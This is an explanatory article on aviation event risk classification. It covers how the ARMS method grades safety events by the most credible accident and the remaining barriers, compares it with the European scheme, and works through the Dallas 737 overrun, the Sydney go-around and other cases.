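# Aviation event risk classification by remaining barriers, and its application to AI outputs

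## What event risk classification is and why aviation adopted it

Event risk classification grades a single safety event, such as a brake failure on landing, by how close it came to an accident and how bad that accident would have been. Airlines use it to sort incoming safety reports and decide which to investigate first. The best-known version is the Event Risk Classification (ERC), which ARMS, a working group of aviation safety specialists, developed between 2007 and 2010. The group designed the method for flight safety, but one can try the same reasoning on an AI system whose filter has just blocked a harmful answer.

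### An overrun without injuries

On the evening of 10 February 2024, an American Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Washington landed at Dallas/Fort Worth and lost much of its braking. The captain asked if the first officer had any brakes on the other side, and the first officer said no, according to AirlineGeeks' *Maintenance Error Led to American 737 Overrun* (2025). The pilots used both the brake pedals and the thrust reversers. Near the end of the runway, the captain told air traffic control "Total brake failure", Newsday reported, citing preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The aircraft stopped in the paved overrun area just past the runway, and all 104 people on board left by airstairs.

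The fault lay in maintenance. Four days earlier, mechanics at the airline's Tulsa base had replaced the aircraft's steel brakes with carbon ones. They mixed up the hydraulic hoses on the right main landing gear and the wiring of the wheel-speed sensors on the left. The anti-skid system, which should release brake pressure on a wheel that starts to skid, therefore worked in reverse on both sides, and the outboard tyres failed. The six mechanics on the job each had more than thirty years' experience, but nobody ran a functional check afterwards, which would have exposed the mistakes.

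A jet with 104 people aboard ran off the end of a runway. The header of the NTSB report, which the blog adamreport (2025) reproduces, lists minor damage and no injuries. Few safety managers would consider the overrun less serious than a passenger breaking a wrist in turbulence, but ranking events by damage and injuries would put it lower.

### Reports, safety management and barriers

Airlines face this question constantly, so they need a consistent way to answer it. A safety management system (SMS) is the set of policies, duties and routines an aviation organisation uses to find hazards and deal with them before they cause an accident. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, sets the worldwide standard for these systems in Annex 19 to its founding convention. In *Operational Risk Assessment* (2009), written on behalf of the ARMS group, Jari Nisula,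 then the Airbus manager for airline safety management systems, lists the four components of an SMS: safety policy and objectives, safety risk management, safety assurance (monitoring whether the measures work) and safety promotion (training and communication). Grading events is part of safety risk management.

A growing number of organisations must do this work. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) extends the SMS requirement to certified heliports and the operators of remotely piloted aircraft on international flights, effective 26 November 2026.

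Event risk classification works mostly from reports filed by pilots, cabin crew, mechanics and ground staff, some because the law requires it and some in confidence. Flight data recordings and observers on routine flights add more. The ARMS group uses "event" for anything that happened and affected safety or could have, however slight it looked (EU law says "occurrence"). An airline may have hundreds or thousands of events on file, most of which ended well.

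They ended well largely because aviation seldom relies on a single protection. *How to Risk Assess Using the New ARMS Methodology* (Nisula, 2010) gives the example of a passenger who smokes in the lavatory. The usual result is a cigarette butt and a report, but the accident to fear is a fire that the crew cannot control. The ban on smoking, the smoke detector, a fire-resistant container, the extinguisher and cabin materials that do not give off toxic fumes all help prevent that accident. Each is a barrier, a term that excludes luck but covers any equipment, procedure or crew action that was designed or trained for and can keep an event from becoming an accident.

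Some barriers keep an aircraft out of a dangerous state, as a windshear detector does. Others bring it back from one, like the collision-avoidance system that warns two crews when their aircraft are converging. A crew's trained response can do the same. On 25 November 2026, a Qantas 737 was approaching Sydney, still without clearance to land, when its pilots saw an Air New Zealand A321 crossing the runway. They broke off the landing and climbed away. Xinhua's *Authorities investigating Qantas aborted landing at Sydney Airport* (2026) reports that investigators will examine the safety defences in place. Since the event caused no damage, its seriousness has to be judged by what could have followed and by the barriers that stood in the way.

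### Severity of what, likelihood of what

The older way to grade a report is with a risk matrix. The analyst chooses a severity class and a likelihood class and reads off the cell where they meet. ICAO describes the matrix as widely used in many domains, including aviation. The two scales have a fairly clear meaning for a future hazard, but they lose that meaning when applied to a past event.

To show why, the ARMS group invented an event, which happens to resemble the later one at Dallas. A single-aisle aircraft with 110 passengers almost runs off the end of the runway on landing because a maintenance error has reduced its braking. The outcome is a few blown tyres.

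The analyst could grade the severity of what actually happened, which was the blown tyres. Alternatively, the analyst could grade the most likely accident, an overrun with some injuries and few if any deaths, or the worst case, an overrun that kills everyone. It is also unclear whether to consider a larger aircraft with more passengers, or an airport with more dangerous ground beyond the runway. Likelihood is ambiguous too. It might mean the likelihood of the same maintenance error, of near-overruns, or of actual overruns, and each of those could cover this aircraft type at this airport or every type everywhere.

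One analyst may grade the risk of blown tyres from this particular maintenance error, while another may grade the risk of a total loss from overruns of any kind. They will place the event in different parts of the matrix even though both followed the rules. ARMS gave two reasons for developing a new method: this inconsistency and the lack of a proper place for barriers in the old formula.

ICAO settled one of these points in its manual of the time by telling analysts to base severity on the worst foreseeable situation. But Nisula observed that this tends to be one in which everybody dies. If analysts apply the rule faithfully, they put a great many landing events in the top class, where the severity scale no longer distinguishes between them. Rating events by their actual outcome errs in the opposite direction, because a near miss in the air injures nobody and damages nothing.

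Nisula's second example comes from ICAO's training course. Fuel has spilled over an area of about 25 metres by 5 beside an Airbus A310 that is ready to leave the gate. In the course's model answer, the consequence is fire, with "remote" probability and "hazardous" severity, which gives the index 3B, acceptable with mitigation. Nisula objected that nobody can say what 3B refers to. It might cover spills from A310s, spills at that airport, or all fuel spills. Just two options each for the aircraft, the airport, the time of day and the activity (pushback or refuelling) give sixteen "similar" events that the index might or might not describe.

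Both examples involve the same mistake. Frequency is a property of a class of events, so a single past event has no frequency until somebody assigns it to a class. The analyst using the matrix has to choose that class, and often does so without noticing.

### The risk that ARMS chose

Nisula's remedy was to make the analyst state which risk is at issue. For an event that ended safely there are at least four candidates:

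- the risk that the event was an accident, which is zero, because there was no accident;
- the risk that it would have escalated into an accident that day, given what had already happened;
- the risk that exactly the same event happens again and ends in an accident, which is also zero, because no event repeats in every detail;
- the risk that a similar event happens in the future and ends in an accident.

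Users of the older matrix tried to estimate the risk from similar future events, which led to the problems described above. ARMS instead chose the risk that the event would escalate on the day, and named it event-based risk. In the made-up landing, this is the risk the 110 passengers faced while the aircraft was still rolling with weakened brakes. It does not change when other events occur. Nisula also described it less formally as how hair-raising the event was.

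ARMS knew that assigning a risk to a past event was odd. It had adopted the decision analyst Douglas Hubbard's definition of risk as a state of uncertainty where some of the possibilities involve a loss, and yesterday's landing is no longer uncertain. The group therefore froze the circumstances as they were (the airport, the weather, the crew, the aircraft), accepted that the barriers which failed had failed, and treated only the rest of the sequence as uncertain. Some readers evidently suspected that the result was a severity score under another name, since Nisula also addressed that doubt. Nisula replied that the safety margin left in the event supplies the element of probability.

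This seems a fair reply, but the choice limits what the grade can show. A grade for event-based risk doesn't measure how often mechanics cross brake hoses or show how likely the next case is. The risk has changed by the following morning anyway, because an analyst looking ahead would assume that every barrier is working again. The definition removes the argument over which events are similar enough to count, but the analyst still has to judge whether the event could have become an accident and how strong the remaining barriers were, as Nisula conceded.

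ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024) is more favorable, describing the grading of barriers by subject experts as far less subjective than a typical matrix assessment. This is the opinion of ICAO's safety management panel, and the guidance gives no trial results to support it.

### Why frequency stays out of the grade

Leaving frequency out also avoids an error of arithmetic. Safety departments like to add up the grades of similar events, for instance to compare airports or to follow a trend over a year. Suppose that each event of some type has severity *S* and that the type occurs *n* times a year. If likelihood is part of every grade, each event scores *S × n*. Adding up the year's events then gives

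*n × (S × n) = S × n²*

Frequency has entered twice and severity only once.

Suppose one airport has two collision-avoidance alerts a year and another has ten, all of severity 5. If each alert's grade is its severity multiplied by likelihood, measured here by the yearly count, the first airport totals 2 × (5 × 2) = 20 and the second 10 × (5 × 10) = 500. The second looks twenty-five times as risky, although it had five times as many events of the same kind. If likelihood is left out, the totals are 10 and 50, which gives the correct ratio of five. Real matrices sort likelihood into a few classes instead of using raw counts, which makes the distortion less regular but does not remove it.

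Grades also become outdated. An analyst who rates an event "low" for likelihood in January may see five more like it by June. To stay consistent, the analyst would have to raise the January grade, then raise all the grades again if similar events kept occurring, which no safety office has time to do.

Frequency also matters, but ARMS handled it separately from event classification. The group distinguished an event from a safety issue, which is a defined, continuing problem found across events, such as windshear on the approach to Hong Kong or fatigue on overnight flights. Several similar events usually reveal an issue, though one severe event can be enough. Sydney had six other runway incidents in 2026 before the Qantas go-around. Each is an event with its own grade, while an underlying problem with runway crossings at Sydney would be a safety issue.

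The group wrote a companion method for safety issues, the Safety Issue Risk Assessment (SIRA). It multiplies four factors: how often the triggering event occurs, how often the barriers fail to keep the aircraft out of a dangerous state, how often the barriers meant to recover from that state fail, and how severe the accident would be. The likelihood is clearly defined because the frequency is always that of the triggering event. SIRA assesses future risk, so the analyst treats all the barriers as working at the start, whereas in a past event some have already failed.

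Nisula argued for separating events from the issues behind them because only the issues can still be managed. American Airlines could not change the landing of 10 February, but it inspected its whole 737 fleet for crossed connections, required mechanics to label hoses before removing them, and added a test that detects a swap.

### The ARMS group and the purpose of the ERC

ARMS originally stood for Airline Risk Management Solutions, but ICAO now says the A stands for "Aviation". The group began work in June 2007 and had put in more than 150 working days by mid-2009. Its members were mainly airline safety staff, along with people from maintenance organisations and air traffic control. They wanted practitioners to write the method because they thought this would make it usable, and they accepted that it would never be completely scientific.

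The ERC is the first step in the process they designed. A trained analyst grades each incoming event within a day or two, often from little more than the initial report, to identify the few that need urgent action and give the rest a provisional value in the database. The grade does not establish what went wrong or whether the airline's wider risk is tolerable. In a training presentation for ICAO, *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies*, Chakib (2021) told participants that the ERC "does not replace a safety risk assessment".

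To grade an event, the analyst asks what the most probable accident would have been if the event had escalated, and how effective the remaining barriers between the event and that accident were. The two answers determine a cell in a small matrix. Each cell has a colour that shows urgency and a risk index between 1 and 2500.

The ARMS group no longer meets and plans no further development of the method. ICAO lists among the method's limitations that nobody has reviewed it since 2010 and that it has no current custodian. The method is still in use, and anyone may teach it without a licence. The insurance broker Gallagher (2026) was still recommending it in July 2026. EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme* (2020) sets out a related scheme that EU authorities use. ICAO's guidance allows each user to change the index values and the boundaries between the colours, so the same grade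 may mean different things at different airlines.

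## Choosing the accident the event could have become

The first ERC question is which accident would have been the most credible outcome if the event had escalated. The answer places the event in one of four rows, which the ARMS group defined as follows.

| Row | Threshold | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic accident | Loss of the aircraft, or three or more deaths | Loss of control, mid-air collision, uncontrollable fire |
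| Major accident | One or two deaths, several serious injuries, or major damage to the aircraft | High-speed collision on a taxiway, serious turbulence injuries |
| Minor injuries or damage | Minor injuries or minor damage to the aircraft | Pushback accident, slight weather damage |
| No accident outcome | No injury or damage could have followed | Delay, diversion, one person falling ill |

The top row is broad enough to include a crash that kills three people, one that kills three hundred, and an aircraft that burns out after everyone has left it. The lower rows leave a small gap, because a single serious injury, such as a flight attendant's broken leg, fits neither the major nor the minor definition.

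The bottom row is a single merged cell, so every event in it gets the same score, as ICAO notes. The other three rows each have four cells, one for each grade of remaining barriers. An analyst who picks the bottom row has finished, because if no accident was possible, there are no barriers against it to grade.

### Neither the likeliest outcome nor the worst

In one of Nisula's examples, an aircraft landed safely in a rainstorm. The landing could have become any of three accidents: a low-speed overrun with many injuries, an excursion into airport structures with several deaths, or a high-speed overrun that killed nearly everyone.

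Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 aircraft land in the same conditions. Of these, 9,900 stop safely, 90 overrun at low speed, 9 hit structures and 1 overruns at high speed. If analysts graded against the most probable outcome, a safe landing, nearly every report in the database would fall in the bottom row. The worst outcome, a high-speed overrun, accounts for only one accident in a hundred. The phrase "if the event had escalated" excludes the 9,900 safe landings. Of the remaining 100 landings, 90 are low-speed overruns, so a low-speed overrun is the accident outcome to grade, and it probably belongs in the major row.

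In this example, "most credible" means the most probable accident, and Nisula used both phrases for the same question. But an accident can be credible without being the most probable one. An older edition of ICAO's manual described a credible case as one where it is reasonable to expect the assumed combination of extreme conditions within the system's operational life. It also acknowledged that a worst credible case is often hard to distinguish from a mere coincidence. ICAO's current guidance calls the ERC question "subtly different" from asking for the worst outcome, but it gives no threshold either, so the analyst has to decide what counts as credible.

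### The rules in order

The analyst first imagines how the event could have escalated. Nisula named three usual routes: what the people involved might have done, how the hazard might have interfered with the flight, and how the barriers might have behaved.

The analyst keeps improbable scenarios on the list at this stage, because grading the barriers will account for their low probability later. The analyst then picks the most credible scenario that ends in an accident and reads off its row. If several seem credible, the ARMS group instructs analysts to grade each separately and keep the highest risk index.

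Assessors can keep improbable accidents in consideration and still pick the most credible one, as the case of a passenger smoking in the lavatory shows. The many barriers against a serious fire make it very unlikely, but fire and its fumes are how a cigarette would cause an accident, so a fire is still the most credible accident. Nisula insisted on grading the event against a fire despite the low probability.

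### A kite on the approach

Classifying the group's example of a kite in the path of an approaching aircraft requires the last of these rules, because the event could credibly have led to either of two accidents.

In one possible accident, people in the cabin are hurt, for instance because the pilots swerve to avoid the kite. This belongs in the matrix's row for minor injuries. Little would prevent a sudden manoeuvre from injuring an unbelted passenger, so the remaining barriers count as minimal, and the matrix gives a value of 20.

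In the other scenario, the crew loses control of the aircraft, which belongs in the catastrophic row. For that to happen, the aircraft would have had to hit the kite, the kite do serious damage, and the crew fail to manage the result. The remaining barriers against this outcome are rated effective, so the score in the matrix is 50.

The event scores 50. An analyst who considered only the more likely accident would have recorded 20. The worse accident does not always decide the grade, however. If only luck had kept the passengers from being hurt, the cabin injuries would have scored 100 and decided it instead.

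Both results depend on grading the barriers separately for each accident. The same flight had weak protection against bruises and strong protection against a crash, so the analyst has to name an accident before judging how good the barriers were. The weak point is again the word "credible", because another analyst who considered loss of control far-fetched would apply the same rules and get 20.

### Why the outcome must be an accident

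A maintenance department might want to stop earlier in the sequence. Suppose mechanics leave tools inside an aircraft, it flies without any symptoms, and someone finds them afterwards. From the hangar's point of view the bad outcome is the release of an unairworthy aircraft. Nisula called stopping at such an intermediate state a common mistake. The analyst should continue to the accidents that could have followed in flight. Nisula's slides show three for the forgotten tools:

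- temporary control problems that injure passengers;
- computer failures that overload the crew until they fly into the ground on approach;
- serious computer damage followed by loss of control.

Nisula's reason was that safety work exists to prevent accidents, so the grade has to refer to one. "Unairworthy" is also impractical as the outcome to grade against, because it has no fixed severity and covers a missing placard as well as crossed flight controls. In addition, once an unairworthy aircraft has left the hangar, every barrier against its release has failed, so the event gets the worst possible barrier grade. The same event still has barriers left against loss of control, such as backup systems and a trained crew.

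### When the crew's skill decides the row

The two ERC questions are supposed to stay separate, with barriers counted only in the column. An analyst who moves an event to a lower row because the crew would probably have coped has let a barrier affect the severity.

In two of its own examples, a missing cockpit door and a hydraulic failure, the ARMS group counts barriers when choosing the row. It puts both events in the bottom row, with an index of 1, partly because a crew would notice the missing door and could cope with the hydraulic failure. Noticing and coping are crew actions, and where crews train for them, they are barriers by the group's own definition and belong in the column. By contrast, the group grades the lavatory cigarette against a fire even though the barriers are good.

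The group could reply that the bottom row is for events with no credible route to an accident, and that a crew overlooking a missing door is not a credible route. The bottom row seems right for the door, but for a different reason. A missing door is dangerous mainly if somebody tries to force their way into the cockpit. The event involved no intruder, and the ERC keeps the circumstances as they were, so the analyst can reach the bottom row without mentioning the crew.

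The reply is much weaker for the hydraulic failure. Hydraulic pressure moves the flight controls, landing gear and brakes on most airliners, so the hazard was already acting on the flight. Nisula's own list of escalation routes includes what the people involved might have done, which clearly covers a crew mishandling the failure. Under the rules as written, the analyst should choose an accident, perhaps an overrun or loss of control, and then give the crew and the backup systems full credit in the column. If the barriers were rated effective, the score would be 10 for a major accident or 50 for a catastrophic one.

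Using the bottom row also has a practical defence. Trained crews handle many technical failures without difficulty, and the top row would fill up if analysts graded every one against a crash. Nisula made this complaint about ICAO's "worst foreseeable situation", and it is a fair concern for a method meant to sort reports quickly. But the bottom row has only one cell, so it hides differences between barriers. One crew may work through the hydraulic checklist correctly while another skips half of it, yet both events score 1 once the analyst has decided that crews cope with such failures.

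### "Worst likely" in the European scheme

EU law leaves less of this choice to the analyst. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) sets out the common European risk classification scheme (ERCS), under which authorities grade each occurrence against its "worst likely accident outcome". They first choose the most likely type of accident, called the key risk area. They then estimate how many people it could kill, based on the aircraft's size and how close the aircraft was to populated or high-risk areas, such as a chemical plant.

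*European Risk Classification Sheme* (Pelchen-Medwed, 2023), training material from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), calls the key risk area the "most likely" type of accident on one slide and the "worst likely" type on the next. The most natural reading combines the two, so the analyst picks the most likely type of accident and assumes that it kills about as many people as it could.

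A table in EASA's text of the scheme then gives the severity letter. A dash marks a combination that the table leaves out.

| Key risk area | Over 100 possible deaths | 20–100 | 2–19 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne collision | X | S | M | I | – |
| Aircraft upset (may end in an uncontrolled crash) | X | S | M | I | – |
| Collision on runway | X | S | M | I | E |
| Excursion (leaving the runway or movement area) | – | S | M | I | E |
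| Fire, smoke and pressurisation | X | S | M | I | – |
| Ground damage | – | – | M | I | E |
| Obstacle collision in flight | X | S | M | I | – |
| Terrain collision (aircraft under control) | X | S | M | I | – |
| Other injuries | – | S | M | I | E |
| Security | X | S | M | I | E |

X stands for an extreme catastrophic accident, S for a significant one and M for a major one, which ranks below "significant". I covers a single death, a life-changing injury or substantial damage, and E covers lesser injuries or minor damage. A means no likelihood of an accident. No combination in the table produces A, so the analyst must decide without the table whether the event could have become an accident. The analyst would face the same difficulty with the hydraulic failure.

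Each column has only one letter, so the number of possible deaths sets the severity, while the accident type limits which letters are available. The Qantas go-around at Sydney is clearly an X, because it could have become a runway collision involving airliners with more than 100 seats. The American Airlines overrun at Dallas is less straightforward. The aircraft belongs in the category above 100 deaths, but excursions have no entry there, so the analyst presumably uses the highest letter available for them, S. The missing entry seems to reflect a prior judgement that even a bad excursion seldom kills everyone on a large jet.

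The scheme makes grading more consistent, because two analysts who agree on the accident type and the number of possible deaths must reach the same letter, whichever country they work in. It also distinguishes a crash with five possible deaths (M) from one with two hundred (X), which the ERC puts together in its top row. Chakib called the European method "less bias-prone" on severity, which is plausible, but offered no comparison of analysts' grades to support it.

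The drawback is that some facts about the event no longer affect its severity. An ERC analyst could consider that the Dallas aircraft was moving slowly by the end and choose an overrun with injuries as the potential accident. The European scheme instead treats low energy as a barrier. The ERC also keeps the number of people on board as it was, whereas the ERCS uses the number of potential passengers. Toxic smoke in a parked 180-seat jet with two mechanics inside could kill two people, which is a major accident under the ERC. Under a literal reading of the European size criterion, it is an X.

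Choosing the accident type also still takes some judgement. EASA's definition of an obstacle includes tethered objects, so a kite on a string that threatens an airliner suggests an obstacle collision in flight, which is rated X. An analyst who thinks injuries from a sudden manoeuvre are more likely will choose "other injuries" and, expecting no deaths, rate the event E, four letters lower. The E is also debatable, because a large aircraft alone is enough to put an event in the category above 100 deaths, and the scheme has no rule for an event that fits two categories.

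Both methods are involved when an authority converts an airline's ERC grade. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021) prescribes a direct conversion for the standard four-by-four ERC matrix. The authority works out the severity letter afresh from the type of occurrence and the aircraft's mass group. It keeps only the barrier rating from the airline's grade and discards the row that the airline's analyst chose.

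That can go wrong because the barriers were rated against one particular accident. Suppose the airline considered only cabin injuries from the kite and rated the barriers minimal. If the authority then derives an X from a collision category and a heavy aircraft, the converted grade indicates a catastrophe with almost nothing left to prevent it, even though the ARMS group had rated the barriers against loss of control as effective.

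## Grading the barriers that remained

After naming an accident, the analyst answers the second ERC question by rating how effective the remaining barriers were between the event and that accident. The rating selects one of four columns in the matrix: effective, limited, minimal or not effective.

### From the full list to the barriers that count

The analyst first lists the barriers that normally stand between such an event and the chosen accident. Suppose an aircraft descends towards a hill in cloud, and the chosen accident is a collision with the ground. The list would include approach planning, the published minimum altitude, the pilots' checks on each other and the controller's monitoring of the aircraft's height. The last barrier would be the ground-proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when terrain is dangerously close.

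Next, the analyst excludes the barriers that failed. If the crew plans the descent from a misread chart and goes below the minimum altitude, and neither the other pilot nor the controller notices, the first four barriers get no credit, however well they usually work. If the alarm then sounds and the crew climbs away, the alarm and the trained climb together form the stopping barrier, the one that ends the escalation. The remaining barriers are the stopping barrier and any others still in place behind it. In this example almost nothing is behind it, because pilots in cloud are unlikely to see the hill in time.

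The last step is to judge the number and robustness of the remaining barriers together, as Nisula instructed, because counting alone would mislead. In a hypothetical example, three weak barriers that each fail half the time would let through one case in eight (½ × ½ × ½), while a single barrier that fails once in a hundred times would let through one in a hundred. The multiplication is valid only if the barriers fail independently. Barriers that share a weakness protect less than the same number of independent ones.

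In the case of the cigarette in the lavatory, the ban on smoking failed when the passenger lit up. If the crew found only a butt afterwards and no alarm had sounded, the smoke detector probably failed too. That leaves the fire-resistant container, the extinguisher and the cabin materials as barriers. Materials that give off no toxic fumes protect passengers from poisoning but do not put out a fire, so they are a stronger barrier against an accident involving fumes than against one where the crew loses control of a burning aircraft.

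### The four columns

The ARMS group defined the columns by short descriptions and examples.

| Column | What remained | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | A good safety margin, typically several good barriers | A passenger smokes in the lavatory; the accident is a fire in flight |
| Limited | An abnormal situation that is harder to manage, but with a considerable margin left | A moderate loading error makes the aircraft slightly difficult to lift off |
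| Minimal | One or more barriers, but with very little effect in total | A ground-proximity warning sounds just before the aircraft would have hit the ground |
| Not effective | Only pure luck, or exceptional skill that is neither trained nor required | An aircraft with weakened brakes stops just before the end of the runway |

Chakib also puts events that did end in the accident in the last column, which makes sense because no barrier held.

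The loading error involves a rare exception to the rule that the analyst keeps the circumstances as they were. Before departure, the crew receives a loadsheet, which gives the aircraft's weight and balance. If the figures are moderately wrong, the nose may rise too easily or not easily enough at take-off, and a trained crew can usually correct for it. But Nisula allowed the analyst to consider that someone who typed or misread a number could have made a bigger error. The likely reason is that the size of such an error is a matter of chance, since one wrong digit may add a hundred kilograms or ten thousand. An analyst who uses the exception should then regrade the barriers, because the crew may not be able to correct for a larger imbalance.

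The fuel spill under the Airbus A310 shows how the group arrived at "limited". Nisula chose a fire under the aircraft, with consequences in the major row, as the accident outcome. The engines were not running, and the aircraft was ready for pushback. Four considerations then determined the column:

- a fire needs something to ignite it, and ignition sources near the aircraft were few or forbidden;
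- if the fire had started later, the aircraft would no longer have been standing on the fuel;
- the cabin structure would have held back an outside fire for some time;
- some exits, and possibly the jetty, would have been available for an evacuation.

"Limited" seems a reasonable grade, but not all of these are barriers. The ban on ignition sources, the cabin structure and the exits are, because somebody designed them to prevent or limit such an accident. The aircraft's departure is not, because it was scheduled anyway and would have taken the aircraft away from a later fire only by good timing. The jetty is also doubtful, since Nisula describes the scene as having no jetty at the aircraft, and it could have helped only if somebody brought it back in time. Without those two items, a stricter analyst might consider "minimal".

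### When only luck is left

Nisula put the invented near-overrun with weakened brakes in the last column because no barriers were left and only luck or favourable conditions stopped the aircraft on the runway. A physical net at the end of the runway would have counted as an extra barrier.

This grade is debatable. Besides wheel brakes, most airliners have thrust reversers, which are designed to slow the aircraft and which crews train to use. The American Airlines pilots at Dallas used theirs. If the reversers in the invented landing could still reduce the speed when the brakes failed, they were a remaining barrier under the group's definition, and "minimal" would fit better. That would lower the index for a major accident from 500 to 101. Nisula's grade holds if the reversers had already slowed the aircraft as much as they could and it was still going too fast for the crew to be sure of stopping.

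A skilled crew is one of aviation's main protections, but it can be luck that a crew has the exceptional skill an emergency requires. Suppose an airliner loses all engine power and is too high to land at the only airfield within reach. The captain, who flies gliders at weekends, sideslips the aircraft to lose height quickly and lands it undamaged. The airline had never taught its crews to do this in an airliner or required them to know how. The captain's skill was real, but it was luck that this captain was on duty, because another crew could have followed all its training and still crashed.

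Under the group's definition, a barrier must be something designed or trained for, so the sideslip does not count. Correctly following a practised drill for a failed engine does count, even if the drill is difficult. If the airline later taught the sideslip to all its captains, the same landing would have a barrier to count, and its column would change even though the danger to the passengers might have been the same.

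This exclusion is awkward because the ERC is supposed to measure the risk on the day, with the crew that was actually flying. The passengers were safer with a glider pilot at the controls than they would have been with most other captains. The exclusion is easier to defend as a rule about what an airline may take credit for. An airline that rated the barriers "effective" because of one remarkable landing would overlook that it had no protections of its own left. One success is also weak evidence that even this captain could do it again.

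Another drawback of excluding luck is that events with very different chances of ending in an accident can get the same grade. In *Event Risk Scoring*, an article for the risk consultancy DNV, Smith (2018) notes that chance helps determine how close an event came to an accident. For example, two aircraft that cross paths unseen in an almost empty sky might collide once in ten thousand such crossings, while two aircraft in a busy circuit around an airfield might collide once in fifty. If no barriers remained in either case, both events go in the same column, although the second was two hundred times as likely to end in a collision. The common European scheme makes some allowance for luck, since one of its eight barriers includes what Chakib's slides call "providence".

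### Two encounters in the air

In one of the ARMS group's examples, an aircraft's collision-avoidance system raises an alert in crowded uncontrolled airspace. The group graded the remaining barriers as minimal, even though the system worked as designed.

The accident outcome is a mid-air collision, which belongs in the catastrophic row. The analyst then reviews the barriers against it. In uncontrolled airspace no controller is responsible for keeping all the aircraft apart, and the analyst gives this absent barrier no more credit than a failed one. Planning, radio calls and right-of-way rules may help, but they had not kept the two aircraft off converging paths by the time of the alert. The pilots may still have been able to see each other, although in crowded airspace they also had other traffic to watch. The remaining barriers were therefore the alert, the crew's trained response to it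 and perhaps a last-second sighting.

A collision alert is a strong barrier in that crews practise the response and it usually works. But it comes late, and few other barriers remain if it fails. In busy airspace, a sudden climb or descent could also bring the aircraft closer to a third one. The ground-proximity warning in the table is graded the same way, so the group evidently used "minimal" for events in which a last-resort warning was almost the only barrier left. In the catastrophic row, a "minimal" grade gives an index of 502.

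The same alert under a controller's supervision might put the event in a better column, for instance if the controller had already seen the conflict and was giving instructions. But if the controller had caused the conflict and had not noticed it, air traffic control would have failed as a barrier, and the event would probably be as serious as the one in uncontrolled airspace.

The second encounter was between an airliner and a microlight, a very light aircraft with one or two seats. Radar did not reliably show the microlight. The airliner's pilot saw it, and the two aircraft passed each other. The group graded the remaining barriers as not effective.

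The accident outcome is again a mid-air collision. A controller cannot reliably keep an airliner away from an aircraft that appears on radar only some of the time, so radar separation gets no credit as a barrier. Collision-avoidance systems detect other aircraft by their transponders, which reply to radio signals. If the microlight had no working transponder, the airliner's system could not have warned its crew, and the only remaining barrier was the pilots' ability to see the other aircraft.

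Looking out for other aircraft is a weak protection against something as small as a microlight. If the two aircraft were approaching head-on at a combined speed of 150 metres per second, they would be 1.8 kilometres apart twelve seconds before meeting. At that distance, a microlight with a ten-metre wingspan would look about three-fifths as wide as the full moon, and its wings and body would look much thinner than that. In those twelve seconds, a pilot who is also flying the approach and talking on the radio would have to notice the microlight, recognise the threat and move a large aircraft out of the way.

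The group evidently regarded the sighting as luck. This is clearly right if the pilot saw the microlight only as it went past, because the sighting then did nothing to prevent a collision. It is less clear if the pilot saw the microlight early enough to turn away. Pilots are trained and required to look out for other traffic, and the group's definition of the last column covers skill only if it is neither trained nor required. An analyst who follows that wording would count the lookout as a weak barrier and choose "minimal". The choice matters because, in the catastrophic row, "minimal" scores 502 and the last column scores 2500.

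The group's stricter grade is still defensible. Pilots are trained to look outside, but small aircraft are hard to see. If a trained pilot would miss most microlights in those conditions, then spotting this one depended mainly on where the pilot happened to be looking. On this reasoning, a barrier can be formally in place but so unreliable in the circumstances that its success is hardly different from luck.

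### What stopped the accident and what was left

The ARMS group's guidance appears to contradict itself. Analysts must count the barrier that worked and those behind it, but the group also warns them to consider "what was left" rather than grade an event by "what stopped the accident sequence". The barrier that worked is what stopped the sequence, so it is not immediately clear how an analyst can follow both instructions.

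The two instructions are consistent if the analyst judges the event from the moment after the last failed barrier, when nobody yet knew how it would end. The barrier that stopped the event still remained at that moment, so it belongs on the list, but only with the strength one could have expected from it beforehand.

A little arithmetic makes this clearer, although the ERC does not require any. Let *f* be the chance that a barrier fails in the circumstances of the event. If the barriers are independent, the chance of an accident from that moment on is

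*f* (stopping barrier) × *f* (next barrier) × … × *f* (last barrier)

In the hill example, suppose that the alarm and the climb would fail in one case out of ten with so little time left, and that the pilots would fail to see the hill in nine cases out of ten. The chance of a crash was then 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, or about one in eleven. If an analyst counts the alarm as certain to work because it worked this time, its chance of failure becomes zero, and so does the product. By that reasoning, every event that ended safely had perfect barriers, and the column would not distinguish between such events.

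This also explains why a barrier that worked can earn almost no credit. By the same kind of estimate, three good barriers against a cabin fire that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in a thousand. The alarm worked and the aircraft missed the hill, but that aircraft came far closer to an accident than the one with the cigarette.

Grading an event only by what stopped it can also make it look worse than it was. In the Qantas event at Sydney, two pilots saw the other aircraft in time and went around. Had they not seen it, they would probably have gone around anyway, because they had no clearance to land and pilots must not land without one. An analyst should include that rule among the remaining barriers, though any grade would be provisional because investigators have yet to establish how well each defence was working.

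The error is greatest when something other than a barrier stopped the event. Suppose a refuelling worker happens to notice an unlatched engine cover while the pilots are still in the terminal. An analyst who looks only at what stopped the event will choose "not effective", because the worker noticed the cover by chance. But the pilots' procedures still required them to walk around the aircraft and inspect it, so "limited" might be justified, depending on how visible the latch was.

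The rule for the last column must therefore apply only when luck was all that was left, not whenever luck happened to come first.

### Why the columns have no exact limits

The group did not set exact limits between grades such as "limited" and "minimal", and Nisula gave the complexity of barrier systems as the main reason. The failure of one vital barrier can make the whole system fail, while the loss of a different one only reduces the margin. Barriers also affect one another, and people can bypass them or switch them off. Nisula concluded that there are no simple rules for judging how effective the remaining barriers are.

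The need for speed is another reason. Nisula thought that analysts should be able to choose among the four columns using the two questions, without needing the guidance text. Each organisation may also write more specific guidance for its own operation. Nisula suggested that ready-made flowcharts might work for simple, recurring events such as harmless bird strikes.

These are good reasons not to use a universal formula. A fixed number of barriers for each column would ignore their strength, and a table of failure rates would need data that few airlines have for every combination of aircraft, crew and weather. The barriers can also be hard to put in order. ICAO lists as one of the method's limitations that it relies on a linear model of how accidents happen, which conflicts with approaches that study the whole system. In the microlight encounter, for example, the controller, the warning system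 and the pilots were all supposed to be monitoring at the same time, so it is not obvious which barrier was "behind" another.

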